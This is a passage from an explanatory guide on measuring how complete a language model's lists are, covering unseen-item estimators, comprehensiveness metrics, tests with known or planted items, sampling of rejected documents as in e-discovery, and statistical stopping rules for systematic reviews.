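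- unseen items = *h*₁*n*₁ + *h*₂*n*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*n*ₖ
- *h*ₛ = −(−*t*)ˢ × P(*B* ≥ *s*)

*B* is the number of successes in *k* trials that each succeed with probability 1 ÷ (*t* + 1). The signs alternate, so items seen once raise the estimate and items seen twice lower it. The probability P smooths the estimate by reducing the later terms. Without it, the terms would grow as *t*, *t*² and *t*³, and small changes in the counts would cause huge swings in the estimate. The researchers set *t* to 100 and chose *k* from 6, 8 and 10 by testing each on held-out data.

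The table shows six of the models. The theorem figures include only results with "theorem" in the name.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% | 589 | 1,096 | 54% |
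| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total because more of its theorems appeared only rarely in its answers. All the models repeated famous items. The most frequent theorems, such as the Pythagorean theorem, often each made up more than 5% of a model's valid entries. A theorem that appeared once in every list of 20 would make up about 5%.

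Li, Xin and colleagues conclude that models typically express 20% to 50% of the knowledge they encode. But on theorems, seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total, which is above that range. The range fits the results on some of their other tasks better.

To check the method, the researchers hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but they extended the data by a factor of only one to three, while the totals in the table extend it by 100. The models are also old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

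Even if the totals are right, they don't show that a list is complete. The largest disease estimate, 7,564, is 64% of the number of diseases in the catalog.

### Measuring an answer against a set of texts

When a user has texts on the subject but no reference list, a model can look for facts in the texts that the answer lacks. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tested three ways to do this in a study published at the ACL conference in 2026:

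- **Comparing statements:** a model splits the answer and the texts into single facts, removes irrelevant ones and decides which facts in the texts follow from a fact in the answer.
- **Comparing replies to questions:** a model writes questions about the texts and the answer, answers them from each source and compares the replies.
- **One request:** a model reads the question, the texts and the answer together, then lists the covered and missing facts.

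In each case, the score is recall, measured against the relevant facts in the texts.

The researchers measured how often the scores agreed with known labels on two sets of contradictory texts. In WikiContradict, people had labeled 1,200 answers by whether each used both, one or neither of two conflicting Wikipedia passages. In 500 examples from ConflictBank, the researchers knew which texts matched each statement.

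With the best model for each method, the single request agreed with the labels 85% of the time and the question method 81%. The question method depended less on the choice of model. The statement method did worst with every model, probably because it compared facts without their context.

People also checked the covered and missing facts that each method listed for 50 answers. The lists were fully correct for 88% of answers with the single request, 66% with questions and 48% with statements. The statement method often marked covered facts as missing or missing facts as covered. The question method tended to miss relevant facts and list others twice. With long texts, the single request sometimes failed to match a fact stated in different words.

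Agreement with the labels is a loose test of the scores. If an answer used one of the two passages, any score between 0 and 1 counted as correct, whether it was 0.10 or 0.90. The methods also gave different scores to the same answers. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, gpt-oss-120b's answers averaged 0.71 by the question method and 0.83 by the single request. A score of 0.83 therefore doesn't mean that 17% of the facts are missing. However, both methods gave the same models the highest and lowest completeness scores of the five.

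None of the methods can find an item that the texts lack. Dejl and colleagues also warn that if the texts contain false information, an answer loses points for leaving it out. For a complete-list question, the single request is most useful for listing possible omissions for a person to check. Supplying texts should also help, because models often overlook omissions when they review a list without texts.

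### Looking for known items

Another test is to collect items that belong on the list, keep them out of the question and see how many the model names. They can come from an older review, a specialist or a partial register. If the model names 18 of 20, its estimated recall is 90%, but this is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is above 95% requires at least 59 known items, even if the model names all of them.

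This is a form of the two-list method in which the known items are one of the lists. It has the same weakness, because people tend to know the famous items. The tester should include rare items and report recall for them separately.

When a model extracts a list from documents, the tester can plant items in them instead of using a reference list. For example, the tester could add a medicine to copies of 60 patient records and count how often the model lists it. The medicine would go where doctors really mention medicines, because one in a neat table at the top of the record would be too easy to find.

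*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) applies this approach by planting errors in scientific papers. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, just as a list test resamples whole questions. A tester who plants several medicines in one patient's record should also resample whole records.

### Sampling the rejected material

If a list comes from a fixed collection of documents, a person can read a random sample of the documents the search rejected to look for relevant ones it missed. Lawyers do this when they have to hand over every relevant document in a case. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, required a sample of 3,000 documents for reviews that used software to rank documents. The sample contained 500 documents that the review had accepted, 500 that people had rejected and 2,000 that the software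 had excluded before anyone read them. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

Blinding the reviewers matters because they may be biased if they know that every document in a sample came from the rejected pile, as ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* points out.

Here is the court's calculation with imaginary numbers.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
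|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10,000 | 450 of 500 | 9,000 |
| Rejected by people | 20,000 | 10 of 500 | 400 |
| Excluded by software | 170,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 1,700 |

Estimated recall is 9,000 ÷ 11,100 = 81%. Only 1% of the documents excluded by software were relevant, but those make up 15% of all the relevant documents. The uncertainty in the sample of excluded documents alone puts recall anywhere from about 75% to 86%.

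According to the order, a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but isn't enough to show that the review was adequate, because it also matters how important the missed documents are. Ahmadia and colleagues, some of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, reject the idea that a review is complete at a fixed recall of 75% or 80%. They recommend setting targets for recall and precision in advance, based on what is at stake.

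Systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a question, often aim higher. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, use a target of 95% recall with 95% confidence. Suppose reviewers have found 190 relevant studies and 5,000 records remain unread. Recall is below 95% if at least 11 of the unread records are relevant, because 190 ÷ 201 is 94.5%. If 11 were relevant, a random sample of 1,200 unread records would have less than a 5% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers who read such a sample and find nothing relevant can therefore stop.

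Simpler stopping rules are risky. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) cites simulations of stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row. In the worst 5% of runs on one set of records, recall was 53% or lower. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) found no simple rule that reliably caught every relevant study in 35,000 simulated screenings. On average, finding them all required reading 2.9% of the records in one review and 76.9% in another.

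For a model's list, the rejected material could be the search results that an agent dismissed or the passages of a record that it took nothing from. Sampling this material can't reveal a study that the search never retrieved. The court order likewise assumes someone has already established that the collection is complete. A closed-book list has no rejected material to sample.

### Accepting or rejecting a list

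Before seeing the list, the user should set one limit for omissions and another for made-up items, based on how much harm each error would do. The limit for omissions should also name any items that must not be missing.

Costs can also help determine when to stop searching. In the example with ten runs, another run should add about 1.2 new items. If a run and its checking cost $30 and a missing item costs $100, another run is worthwhile until the expected number of new items falls below 0.3.

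The test itself has four steps:

1. Check every entry, or a random sample if the list is long. If none of 59 sampled entries is false, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the entries are false.
2. Estimate the share of missing items with the best method available for the setting, as shown in the table below.
3. Compare the less favorable end of each confidence interval with the limit, and accept the list only if it passes both tests.
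4. If it fails, remove false entries or search for more items, then repeat the test with new samples and new known items. The old known items are no longer a fair test once the user has added the missing ones.

| Setting | Test for omissions | What the test can't find |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Known items, or a second list from a different source | Items that neither source has |
| Extraction | Planted items and a sample of unused passages | Items missing from the record |
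| Compilation by search | Known items and a sample of rejected results | Items on pages that no search reached |

Suppose the user with the 47 items accepts at most 5% false entries and 10% missing items. The user has checked every entry, so the list meets the limit on false entries. It also seems to meet the limit on missing items, because the estimate from two runs is 94% complete, but both runs came from the same model and may have missed the same items. The user then takes 20 items from a specialist database and finds 14 of them on the list, which is 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. The whole interval is below the required 90%, so the user should reject the list as incomplete, although the valid entries are still useful.

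An accepted list should come with a note on how the user tested it and what remains unknown. For example, the note might read, "We checked all 140 trials against the registry on December 1, 2026. The list included 59 of 60 known trials (98%, 95% interval 91% to 100%). We did not look for unregistered trials, and the known trials came mostly from English-language journals, so we can't estimate how many trials published in other languages are missing."
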